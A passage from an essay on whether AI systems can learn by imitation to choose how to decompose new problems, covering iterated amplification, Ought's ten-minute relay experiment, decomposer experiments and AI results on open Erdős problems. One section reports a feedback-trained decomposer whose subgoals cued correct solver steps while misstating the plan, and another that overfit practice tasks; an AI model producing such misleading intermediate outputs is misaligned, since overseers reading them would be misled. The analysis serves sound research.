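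The smallest steps work best here, unlike in the theory of Nadgir and colleagues. Two attempts at a long stretch of moves rarely match exactly, so a system that votes on long stretches needs many more attempts to find a winner. Meyerson and colleagues' formula can be applied with *p* = 0.99 and a 95 per cent target for success on the whole run. Giving each agent 100 moves instead of one would then double the cost, and giving each agent 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000.

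But the researchers, not the system, chose the decomposition. They decided what would count as a step and put the strategy into every prompt. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone. They supplied the strategy to test how well models *execute* a plan separately from whether they have the *insight* to find one. They also remark that models most often suggest this same strategy when they aren't given one.

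Each agent saw the rules, the previous move and the current position, but no other part of the chain. This is the strongest case for the defender's reply about local context. There are six ways to move a disk from one peg to another, so by the count used earlier, it takes 2.7 million bits to specify a chain of this length, yet the strategy that generates it can be stated in two sentences. A chain can therefore be enormously long, and probably absent from any record, without requiring the imitator to make any unfamiliar choice.

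### Carrying out a chain and choosing one

The clockwise rule works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, agents following the same prompt could make 2,097,151 moves without a mistake and still end up with the whole tower on the middle peg. Voting would not catch the problem, because every agent would be applying the rule correctly.

Two kinds of error are involved, and they respond to different remedies. Suppose a system picks a workable decomposition with probability *a*, and then carries out *n* steps, each of which goes right with probability *q*. Leaving aside lucky mistakes, it succeeds with probability

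*a* × *qⁿ*.

If *a* is 0.3, *q* is 0.99 and there are 30 steps, this is 22 per cent. Perfect voting on every step would raise it to 30 per cent at most. Invalid composition rules set a similar limit in Shin and colleagues' experiments, where a perfect solver would have made almost no difference.

Agents can also vote on how to decompose a problem. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had some agents propose ways of splitting a multiplication into two simpler problems and others vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. It chose its own splits, but the task was long multiplication, which schools have taught for centuries.

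Voting may do harm when the problem is less familiar. Meyerson and colleagues state that their method requires the right answer to be at least as likely as any wrong one. Suppose that agents propose the right decomposition 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong one the rest of the time. Requiring a lead of three votes then lowers the chance of choosing the right one to 23 per cent, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to under 2 per cent. If most lawyers would start with fault in the case of the rains, more votes would only make the system more likely to start there too.

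So premise 6 is too strong. When a good strategy determines each next step, smaller steps do remove novelty from the imitator's work, but they don't remove the need for the strategy.

The defender can still try to divide up the choice of strategy. For the rains, one could ask whether payment should depend on harm occurring, whether it should depend on fault, and whether everyone who gains from the cooling should share the cost. Lawyers and legislators have answered questions like these many times. Under liability, as set out earlier, the answers are yes, yes and no, and under insurance they are no, no and yes. The three questions allow eight combinations, and one of them (yes, no, yes) is a common fund that pays out after a failed harvest regardless of fault. Neither of the original decompositions contained that option, but the defender can reach it through small, familiar choices.

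However, the questions are not independent. Fault makes little sense as a condition for an annual premium, which is due before anything has gone wrong. The three questions also came from comparing two existing schemes. Pacioli could have divided his question about the unfinished game too, asking how much each round should count and whether later rounds should count for more, and still have overlooked the unplayed rounds.

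## Whether choosing a decomposition can be learned from demonstrations

If premise 4 is true, a system that learned to imitate other people's splits should do badly on problems unlike the ones it learned from. This is hard to test in a system that splits and solves in one go, because a wrong answer could come from a bad split or a mistake in solving the parts. Some researchers have therefore trained the decomposer separately from the solver.

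### Copying a rule that somebody already has

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained a model, H′, to find sub-questions from demonstrations, as part of their version of iterated amplification. They chose five puzzles that short programs can split up, and used those programs in place of a human. In one puzzle, every shuffle rearranges 64 items in the same way, and the question is where a given item ends up after, say, 13 shuffles. The program's first sub-question is where the item is after 6 shuffles, and its second is where an item in that position is after 6 more. The program then looks up the move for the last shuffle.

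To train H′, the researchers had to consult these programs between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas a network that learned the puzzles from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. They expect a similar difference on realistic tasks because dividing up a task with a helper is easier than doing the whole task alone.

However, every question about shuffles splits in the same way, so a new question was only a new instance. The people who wrote the programs had already made the difficult choices. For example, to find the shortest route through a network, the program compares the solver's best guess at the first move with a second guess or a randomly chosen neighbour, and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination. This puzzle needed the most consultations, but H′ still only had to copy a method that somebody else had devised.

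### Copying splits and copying answers

In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared learning to split questions with learning to answer them, using questions in ordinary language. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, split each question into at most three sub-questions without answering them. They then trained one copy of Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, to imitate the splits and another to imitate GPT-3.5's answers. Some questions were school mathematics problems, and others were about short passages, such as how many field goals two American football teams kicked in the first half of a game.

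After training to imitate GPT-3.5, Vicuna split problems about as well as GPT-3.5 did. With GPT-3.5 as the solver, Vicuna's splits led to a score of 67.0 in mathematics, compared with 65.1 for GPT-3.5's own splits and 62.9 for Vicuna's splits before training. On the passages, the three scores were 55.2, 55.7 and 47.1. Vicuna did much worse when it was trained to imitate GPT-3.5's solving instead. Working from GPT-3.5's splits, it scored 49.0 in mathematics and 13.4 on the passages, below the 21.3 it scored before training.

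Wu and colleagues think this is because answering takes a lot of knowledge, whereas splitting is more abstract. They also wonder why Vicuna lacked the skill if a few demonstrations are enough to teach it. They suggest that decomposition is hard to acquire but easy to copy, much as a law of physics is harder to discover than to learn in class. This helps with problems like those in the demonstrations, but for an unprecedented problem there may be nobody to learn the split from.

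They also tested each decomposer on the kind of question it had not been trained on. The one trained on mathematics scored 51.1 on the passages, and the one trained on passages scored 63.2 in mathematics. The researchers call this strong generalisation, since both scores are only a little below those for GPT-3.5's own splits. But Vicuna before training is a fairer comparison, and the decomposers improved on it by 3.9 points on the passages and 0.2 in mathematics. Training on the same kind of question as the test had added 10.8 and 4.9 points respectively. Most of what the decomposers learned seems not to have transferred to the other kind of question.

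These questions also contained few surprises. When GPT-3.5 chose each sub-question after seeing the answer to the one before, it scored 62.9 on mathematics, slightly lower than when it chose them all in advance. Someone working on a new problem would probably need to change the plan along the way.

### Fewer matches, more solutions

In *programming by example*, a system sees a few inputs with their outputs and must write a program that turns each input into its output. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, give the example of turning [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. One program that does this subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. A decomposer proposes a *subgoal*, the result that the next step should produce. Here the first subgoal is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A solver then writes one instruction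 to reach it, and the two repeat this process until the output is right or they reach the step limit.

The researchers compared two decomposers that worked with the same solver. The first only learned to imitate *reference subgoals*, the intermediate results of the program behind each task. The second learned from these as well, but it also received feedback from the solver. At each training step, it tried a randomly sampled subgoal alongside its current favourite. The reward *R* for a subgoal is, in essence, the logarithm of the probability that the solver then gives to the reference program's next instruction. The sampled subgoal becomes more likely in future if

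*R*(sampled) − *R*(favourite) > 0,

and less likely if the difference is negative.

Feedback can catch a mistake that imitation barely penalizes. In the example, an imitator might propose [7, 0, 2, 3, −1], which matches the reference in three of five places, so it counts as a near miss. But no single instruction can produce it, because the instruction would have to turn one 1 in the input into 0 and the other into −1.

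The main results come from Deepcoder, a collection of tasks about lists of whole numbers. Both decomposers trained on programs of one to four steps, and the longer programs in the table had five. All figures are percentages.

| Decomposer | Subgoals that match the reference | Steps where the solver writes the reference instruction | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.2 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
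| Imitation and feedback | 31.7 | 87.2 | 73.6 |
| Imitation only, longer programs | 63.3 | 64.3 | 33.3 |
| Imitation and feedback, longer programs | 21.5 | 79.8 | 40.7 |

So the decomposer that matched the reference less often solved more tasks. The same happened on Lambdabeam, a harder collection, where feedback raised the share of tasks solved from 58.5 to 64.9 per cent, and from 28.5 to 32.5 per cent on longer programs. Feedback also raised the share from 33.0 to 42.3 per cent on 129 tasks that other researchers had designed to study how people learn rules.

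On Robustfill, a collection of tasks about text, both decomposers scored 94.1 per cent on ordinary programs and 90.8 per cent on longer ones. Each step in these tasks has to produce the next piece of the output, so the decomposer has nothing to choose. Zenkner and colleagues had predicted this result. It suggests that the gains elsewhere have to do with choosing between decompositions, since a general benefit of extra training should have appeared on Robustfill too.

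The evidence from a pretrained language model is weaker. In a single run with Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, feedback raised the number of tasks solved from 61 to 69 out of 200. The model solved 13 tasks only with feedback and 5 only without it. If both outcomes were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten.

### Two readings of the result

Zenkner and colleagues conclude that the quality of a decomposition depends on the solver. This seems partly right, but their experiment also shows how valuable the reference subgoals are. Given the exact reference subgoals at every step, the same solver completed 94.7 per cent of the Deepcoder tasks and 79.8 per cent of the longer ones. A decomposer that reproduced those subgoals perfectly would therefore have beaten the decomposer with feedback by 21 and 39 percentage points respectively.

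So the imitator struggled mainly because it couldn't copy well enough. Its matches fell from 79.2 to 63.3 per cent when programs had one more step than in training, and from 69.9 to 48.5 per cent on Lambdabeam, even though the longer programs used the same kinds of instruction. This supports premise 4 in a mild case, where the problem is new only because it combines more of the familiar steps. Feedback seems to have helped partly by making the decomposer's misses less harmful.

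Still, the reference subgoals were not always best. They failed on about 255 of the 2,000 Deepcoder tasks in each round of testing, and the decomposer with feedback led to a solution in about 63 of these. Fewer than 2 per cent of those solutions matched the reference program. In one case, the reference program took five steps, including three rounds of subtracting one list from another, and the system found a different program that took four.

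Training with feedback but no imitation also failed. The subgoals matched the reference only 2 to 9 per cent of the time, and the system solved fewer than 20 per cent of new tasks, though the researchers ran this test only once. During training, the solver still wrote the right instruction in well over half of the steps. The decomposer had apparently found subgoals that prompted the right response on the practice tasks but mostly failed on new ones.

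The same thing may happen to a lesser extent when both kinds of training are present. An instruction always gives the same result for the same input, so the reference instruction always leads to the reference subgoal. On the ordinary Deepcoder tasks, the solver wrote the reference instruction in 87.2 per cent of steps, but the decomposer had given that instruction's result as the subgoal in only 31.7 per cent. In at least 55 per cent of steps, the solver therefore did what the reference program does after receiving a subgoal that was at least partly wrong. The system allows this because it never checks the result against the subgoal. In those steps the decomposer had produced a better cue for the same split, not a different split, and anyone who read the subgoals to predict the system's next step would have been misled.

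Part of the effect could come from the solver's training, because it had practised on whole tasks and never had to turn a subgoal into an instruction. But Zenkner and colleagues also paired an imitating decomposer with a solver that had practised on the reference subgoals. This pair still solved fewer tasks than the system with feedback in all four comparisons on lists, though one of the differences was small enough to be due to chance.

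A computer generated the reference programs, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have split the tasks. People usually have reasons for their choices, while a generated program may split a task in an odd way. The reward also covered only one step at a time, so the size of the steps followed the generated programs. The decomposer could not learn whether this solver would do better with larger or smaller steps.

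### A split that suits someone else

Which decomposition works best depends on the solver, and this raises an objection separate from the six premises, since it would apply even if the demonstrations covered the choice completely. Suppose a record showed exactly how an expert would split up the case of the rains. She would choose questions that she, or the colleagues she had in mind, could answer. A lawyer might make a lot depend on which official knew what, because courts are used to questioning witnesses. A solver that cannot question anyone would do better with a different split, which it would not get by copying the lawyer's choice faithfully.

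There is evidence that people choose subgoals to suit their own way of thinking. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who wants to walk from work to the post office and has never planned that route. If she already knows how to get to a café along the way, going there first leaves her less to plan, whereas a satnav would not need the café as a subgoal.

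In their theory, a planner counts both the length of a route and the time it takes to find it. If *C*(*a*, *b*) is the expected total for getting from *a* to *b* with a certain method of searching, a subgoal *z* on the way from *s* to *g* is worth setting when

*C*(*s*, *z*) + *C*(*z*, *g*) < *C*(*s*, *g*).

Whether a subgoal helps depends on the search method. On a large street grid, someone who searches outwards in every direction may have to check 221 crossings to find one that is ten blocks away. If she first searches for a crossing halfway there, and then searches from it for the goal, she checks at most 61 crossings in each search, or 122 in total. But a subgoal doesn't help someone who wanders at random. On a ring of eight places, a wanderer takes 16 moves on average to reach the opposite side, and 24 if he must first reach the place halfway there on one side, because he will often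 come across the goal before the subgoal. In an earlier version of the theory, presented in *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020), the best split already depended on how the planner would carry out each part.

Correa and colleagues had 806 participants each learn to navigate one of 30 small networks of eight places, then asked them which place they would set as a subgoal for various trips. Among theories that derive subgoals from their purpose, the researchers' own, combined with a method that searches a little deeper on each attempt, best matched participants' choices. A simple rule, choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes, matched even better. The rule mostly picks the same places as the theory, so people may use something like it as a shortcut.

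This is only moderate evidence about how people really plan, since the participants were reporting their own subgoals. When several routes were equally short, participants had taken one through the subgoal they later named 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent expected by chance. They had also completed 60 trips before the questions began, so they were choosing subgoals in a familiar place.

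A defender of imitation has a good reply to the objection about the solver. If people's splits suit people, they should also suit a solver that imitates people. The reply is weaker where the solver imitates badly or has learned to solve problems in its own way, as X may in iterated amplification. Wu and colleagues tested how much the solver matters by giving the same splits to three different models. These are the scores on the passages:

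| Source of the splits | Vicuna as solver | GPT-3.5 as solver | GPT-4 as solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna before training | 26.6 | 47.3 | 79.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 77.6 |
| Vicuna trained on GPT-3.5's splits | 33.4 | 61.9 | 81.0 |

The trained decomposer was best or nearly best with every solver, and in mathematics it was best with all three. So a good split can help solvers of very different ability, at least when the questions are in plain language and have an obvious structure.

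The table also suggests that how well a split works depends on the solver. GPT-3.5's splits were 12 points better than untrained Vicuna's when GPT-3.5 was the solver, but slightly worse when GPT-4 was. Training the decomposer improved GPT-3.5's results as a solver by 14.6 points, compared with 6.8 for Vicuna and 1.6 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had written the demonstrations, and the researchers had kept only the splits from which it could reach the right answer, so one would expect the trained decomposer to suit it. But part of the difference may be that GPT-4 was already doing well and had less room to improve.

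### Learning to join steps together

Wu and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might improve a decomposer further. Researchers now disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only been trained on separately.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) are optimistic. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they argue that a model can gain a new skill by composing old ones. They are replying to critics who had argued that reinforcement learning does little more than make a model use some of its existing strategies more often. In their test, as the blog version describes it, a model predicts what certain operations do to a string of letters. For example, if *g* doubles every letter and *f* reverses the order, then *g* turns "on" into "oonn" and *f* turns that into "nnoo".

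Later work partly supports them. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models were trained on chains of three operations and then tested on unseen chains of two to eight. Models trained with reinforcement learning after imitation scored about 40 points higher on average on the unseen chains than models trained only by imitation, but there was little difference on chains they had already seen. In another comparison, reinforcement learning on single operations raised accuracy on unseen chains from 4.8 to 14.8 per cent, while the same amount of training on chains raised it to 42.6 per cent.

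*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect with pairs of mathematics problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. Practice on pairs also helped with chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters improved from 40.3 to 69.4 per cent, and one with 30 billion from 58.5 to 78.4 per cent.

However, *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that it describes as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. Its models first imitated worked solutions to algebra problems and then practised, with rewards, on chains of three to five such problems. The practice helped a lot if the worked solutions had included some chains of two, but not at all if they had included only single problems, even though the models had the separate skills. The two findings could be reconciled if the earlier training of the language models Yuan and colleagues used had already included chains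 of some sort, but nobody seems to have tested this.

If *Select and Improve* is right, demonstrations have to show people joining steps together, even for a system that later learns from rewards, though short examples may be enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives similar advice for choosing training data, because practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while practising those skills separately may not teach a model to combine them.

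But in nearly all of these experiments, the problem specifies the chain. Anyone who reads *f*(*g*(*x*)) knows that *g* comes first, so the model has to learn to carry out a decomposition, not to choose one. The number game Countdown is a better test of choosing. A player gets several numbers and has to combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. To make 10 from 2, 3, 7 and 9, a player could work out 9 − 7 and 3 + 2 separately, then multiply the results.

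Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on this game by reinforcement learning could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and sums with a structure they had never seen. They learned balanced sums like (9 − 7) × (3 + 2) first, and still had trouble with sums that nest to the right, such as 9 − (7 − (3 + 2)). This may be because a model that writes from left to right has to write "9 −" before it has worked out the rest.

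So models can learn to choose decompositions for combinations they haven't seen, and in this game they did it without demonstrations of the choice. But the game gave them a target number, and simple arithmetic was enough to check whether a sum reached it. Sun and colleagues also used problems whose answers a program could check, and their model still rarely found a new strategy when it needed one. In the failed-rains case, nobody could reward a decomposer for a good split without first deciding what the spraying state owes, or at least how to recognise a fair answer.

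## People and AI systems at work on problems new to them

The people who chose subgoals for Correa and colleagues worked in a familiar setting, unlike someone who meets a problem for the first time. Factored cognition adds another difficulty, because whoever works on one part may know little about the rest. A 2018 experiment put more than a hundred programmers in roughly that position.

### Ten minutes each

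Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, had proposed the experiment as a game on his website, bshlgrs. Each player works on a programming problem for ten minutes and then emails notes to a fresh player. His example came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Rearranging the digits of 41,063,625 (the cube of 345) gives two other cubes, 56,623,104 and 66,430,125. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, including itself.

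One way to split the problem is to rearrange each cube's digits in every possible way and check which results are cubes, but a 12-digit number can have up to about 120 million arrangements. Another is to sort the digits of every cube, which turns all three of the numbers above into 01234566, and look for five cubes whose sorted digits match. Both splits are valid and give the same answer, but the second takes far less work. Once a player has thought of sorting, the remaining steps are easy to delegate, since any programmer can list cubes, sort digits or count matches.

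Shlegeris didn't know how to solve the puzzle when he chose it. He was 75 per cent confident he could solve it in five hours, but expected to get little done in ten minutes. He suggested that the first player might just list three plausible approaches. Later players would each investigate one approach and write a summary, and another player would read the summaries and pursue the most promising approach. He thought ten-second turns would make the game impossible and two-week turns would make it much easier.

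Ben Goldhaber ran the game from September to November 2018 with help from Ought. He replaced the emails with a shared document for notes and a shared window for code. The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 Project Euler problems and solved four.

The players worked for a total of 48 hours, averaging 72 minutes per problem. The organisers estimated that one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Four out of 40 looks poor against that estimate, but the time was spread unevenly. One relay lasted almost seven hours, while 15 had five players or fewer. The organisers did not properly compare the relays with people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on problems of this kind.

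Players solved one problem, Prize Strings, within three turns. The task is to count the possible attendance records over 30 school days for a child who is late at most once and never absent three days in a row. One way is to count day by day, tracking only whether the child has been late yet and how many absences the record ends with. There are only six cases, so one player could explain the method to the next in a couple of sentences.

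Other relays came close. After 13 turns on a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange, the answer was wrong by only 0.00000001. In the longest relay, 41 players worked on Pandigital Step Numbers, a problem about numbers that contain every digit and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made substantial progress, but when the last player finished, one line of their program still failed to record that the first digit of a number had appeared.

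### Choosing a split and passing on what one knows

A relay can fail because nobody finds a good way to divide the problem, or because each player has too little time to learn what the others have done. The 41-player relay seems to have failed for the second reason. Its method may well have been sound, but nobody could understand enough of the program in ten minutes to find the faulty line.

One participant later described opening ten-page documents that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole turn. The participant made the most progress when the notes contained a specific task. On a problem about primes, for example, the group needed a fast test of whether a number is prime. A primality test takes in a number and returns yes or no, so someone can write it without knowing what the primes are for.

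Suppose a problem needs an hour of useful work, and each player spends eight minutes reading the notes to catch up. With ten-minute turns, the work takes 30 players and five hours. With half-hour turns, it takes three players and less than an hour and a half. Suppose instead that the first player has nothing to read, but the notes grow so that each later player needs one minute more than the last. The useful time in successive ten-minute turns is then 10 minutes, 9, 8, and so on, which adds up to only 55 minutes, so the hour of work is never finished, however many people join. Yudkowsky's copies that run for one day each face the same limit. A player who spends a turn shortening the notes can then contribute more than one who writes code, and in at least one document the players proposed doing this.

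The two causes of failure are related, because a split suits a relay when its parts need little explanation. In the million-step Tower of Hanoi run, an agent needed only the rules, the last move and the current position. Searching for a bug can't be separated off in this way, because it requires understanding both what the program should do and what it does. Choosing a split is therefore harder for a relay player than for a person working alone, who doesn't have to explain it to anyone.

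Ought planned a test that would have separated the two causes better. Several people, isolated from one another, would break down a question, and Ought would compare their results with those of one person who did the entire breakdown. Any difference would come from the isolation. If the person working alone also failed, lack of context could not be the reason. Goldhaber's relay had no such comparison, and he later said he could conclude little from it about factored cognition in general, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software might have caused the poor results.

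### Whether people factor problems badly

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought the result was predictable. In 2022 he argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans don't factor problems well. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. Real bureaucrats are mostly decent people who are trying to help, he wrote, so good intentions cannot be what real bureaucracies lack. (He also described the essay as deliberately one-sided, and harsher than his considered opinion.)

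In his second-hand account of the relay, each turn lasted about five minutes. The player he spoke to said that people kept repeating one another's work until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. If some of the four solutions came about this way, decomposition did not contribute to them.

Wentworth's other examples concern people who each have only part of the knowledge a job requires. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve but not how contracts work, and a lawyer knows the reverse. Wentworth expects the two to produce a worse contract than a business owner who also knows the law. He has seen the same problem with product designers and engineers, and notes that companies would gain a lot from solving it but haven't. Even so, the owner and the lawyer may write a better contract together than either would alone.

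He accepted that some problems factor well, such as those people have turned into production lines, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. But a method for making AI safe would have to divide many sub-problems, each with sub-problems of its own, and he thought that a single one people couldn't divide might spoil the whole result.

Steven Byrnes agreed that ten people can design a better and more complicated device than any one of them could. In his experience, however, they do this by constantly explaining things to each other, until each understands much of what the others are doing. They need to because all abstractions are leaky, meaning that details supposed to stay inside one part turn out to matter in another. A problem with a laser may be best solved by changing the algorithm, and a problem with a chip by finding out that the customer's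 real requirements are different. He thought that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not learn enough about each other's work, and that the project would collapse.

Byrnes's examples show why a decomposition may have to change partway through the work. Dividing the design into laser, chip and software is sensible, and engineers have done it many times. But the solution to a sub-question about one part sometimes lies in another part. A specialist who sees only the laser will try to improve the laser, so somebody has to know enough about all the parts to notice that the division should change.

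Wei Dai replied to Wentworth that a tree of copies differs from a company in two ways. Employees have different interests, even when they consciously try to help, and they are expensive, so companies economise on the people who coordinate the others. Economists explain many of the inefficiencies of organisations by conflicting interests, and in their models most of those inefficiencies would disappear if everybody wanted the same thing. Dai was sceptical about HCH for other reasons, but he thought Wentworth had not shown why shared aims and unlimited free labour would still not be enough.

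Wentworth answered that he had worked at companies of about 20 people who mostly did want the same thing, and that they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant gave the example of housemates who trusted one another but spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating who could do what. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. Nobody's aims had changed, but the housemates negotiated less because the price gave them information they had previously had to work out by talking.

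Rohin Shah also saw important differences from human organisations. If every worker is a copy of the same model, its developers only have to work out a good protocol once, whereas a company has to train each employee. He suspected that the relay players would have done much better with a protocol agreed in advance. He also believed Ought had deliberately tested the hardest cases to find where the idea was weakest. Before anyone played, he had predicted in a comment that the puzzle about cubes would take more than 50 times as long in a relay, or about 1,500 players, and that a 45-minute problem would be much more manageable. Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, but thought that if so much depended on it, people should be testing it.

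These replies are good reasons not to judge factored cognition by a game among strangers, but they help more with passing on context than with choosing how to split the problem. A protocol can determine who proposes approaches, who summarises them and when to give up on one, but it can't supply the idea of sorting the digits. Copies with the same aims also have the same blind spots, so if one would keep laying dominoes on the mutilated chessboard, the next hundred very likely would too.

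### AI systems on open Erdős problems

In 2026 several AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve. The systems had no solution to imitate if the problems really were open, but that is not always easy to establish. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős problems, had marked the problems as open because he didn't know of a solution.

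Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set up a more careful test. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open as of August 2026, for their interest and apparent difficulty. Five models each tried to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of 300 dollars and 72 hours, and no human guidance.

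GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released, resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. One of the two involves adding every pair in a set of *n* different whole numbers, multiplying the sums together, and counting the different primes that divide the product. For 1, 2 and 4, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, and three primes (2, 3 and 5) divide their product, 90. Astra took 16 hours to prove the conjecture that, as *n* grows, the smallest possible count grows faster than the logarithm of *n*.

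In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. One was a conjecture about sets in which every selection of numbers has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, or 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of *k* such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2*ᵏ*, and Astra showed that it need not be.

Nobody suggested an approach to Astra during these attempts, so it had to choose one itself, which is a substantial part of the work. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his own research "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". They take this as a reminder that their benchmark tests solving problems, not finding them. But a long proof also needs lemmas, and Astra had to find those itself.

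The repeated attempts give some idea of how much Astra's choices varied. It disproved one conjecture, about colouring infinite graphs, in all six attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom think, after a first look, that the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. The four proofs of the conjecture about primes also seem to contain three. So the model found more than one workable way to tackle the same problem. Since a conjecture is either true or false, they all led to the same verdict, but the disproofs of the graph conjecture ranged in cost from 47 to 271 dollars.

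Two other conjectures were each resolved in only one attempt out of three. Trying again did not help with most of the rest. Adamczewski and Bloom report 172 attempts on 56 unresolved conjectures, all of which failed. If every attempt had had a one-in-three chance, about 57 would have succeeded. However, some of these failures may have had nothing to do with choosing an approach, because a model can have a correct argument and be unable to express it in Lean within the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI result, on an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, whose proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

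The test provides little evidence about small steps. Astra could delegate work to subagents, but in a separate benchmark, delegation and access to a library of papers made no difference to accuracy compared with a basic agent. Astra could also work on a problem for up to three days, whereas a relay player had ten minutes.

### Old ideas in a new arrangement

A model may solve an open problem with a new concept or by combining known ones in a new way. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often come from such combinations, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to an existing method. Bloom thinks a solution to one of his 68 problems would probably contain important new ideas, but both warn that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. When Epoch AI announced the first results, it was still waiting for mathematicians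 to study the five solutions.

Mathematicians have a clearer view of an earlier AI proof. Quanta Magazine reports that it used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. The proof was new as a combination, and bringing in that branch is the sort of choice that premise 4 is about. People have often imported techniques from other fields into their proofs, but none of those proofs showed that this technique would work on this problem.

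On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released or named. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. According to the web page for Epoch AI's benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of the 17 in OpenAI's release.

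For most of these results, the model appears to have chosen the approach itself. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI used one fixed procedure, with an average of about three hours of computing per result. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, describes the procedure as mostly a single prompt telling the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". Such a general instruction contains no hint about any particular problem. But some results did not come from the fixed procedure, including the most celebrated one, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI also did not publish the prompts (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*), so outsiders can't check how much help they contained.

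The origin of an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, is also disputed. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denies this. If the mathematicians are right, people made at least part of the choice that the model seemed to make.

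Mathematicians reacting to the October release have mostly discussed how important the results are or how hard they are to read. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved the result on the Riemann hypothesis would instantly receive a Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. He was judging the theorem, and a great theorem can have a proof made of familiar parts. Another mathematician told Information Age that a paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

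Critics quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* complain that the model goes from a prompt to a solution without clear working in between. Some reviewers also found that other people had already proved some of the results. OpenAI released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups. A finished proof shows which lemmas the model used, but not which alternatives it rejected or why, and that information would help someone learn to choose how to decompose a problem.

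### How the systems learned to choose

The results on open problems count against a strong version of the objection, that no system could choose a good decomposition for a problem nobody has solved. They don't show that a system can learn to do this by imitation. Current models first learn to predict text that people wrote, then practise with rewards for correct answers. Mathematics suits the second kind of training particularly well because a program can check many of the answers. Astra's ability to find useful lemmas may have come from people's proofs, its own rewarded attempts, or both. To find out which, one would have to give the same open problems to a model of similar size trained only to imitate.

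Checking also matters while a model is working. If a proof fails in Lean, the model gets an error and can try another approach, which nobody can do for the failed rains. In less formal research, people have to judge whether the result is good. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two cases in which AI agents worked on open-ended questions from unpublished AI research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. It is unclear from the rejections whether the agents chose a poor line of inquiry or pursued a reasonable one badly.

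## What an imitator can do when no demonstration covers the choice

The objection is most likely to hold for the failed rains, where nobody can check a proposed split. Developers could still have a person choose the split, build a system that asks when it is unsure, or have the system try several splits and compare the answers. They could also train the decomposer on results while keeping it close to an imitator.

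### A person makes the first split

The simplest response is to have a person make the unfamiliar choice of how to divide the problem, and let the system imitate people on the familiar steps that result. The system then doesn't have to predict how people would make that choice. The person can also explain the choice, which becomes a demonstration for similar cases. But the problem is new to the person too, so they may choose badly.

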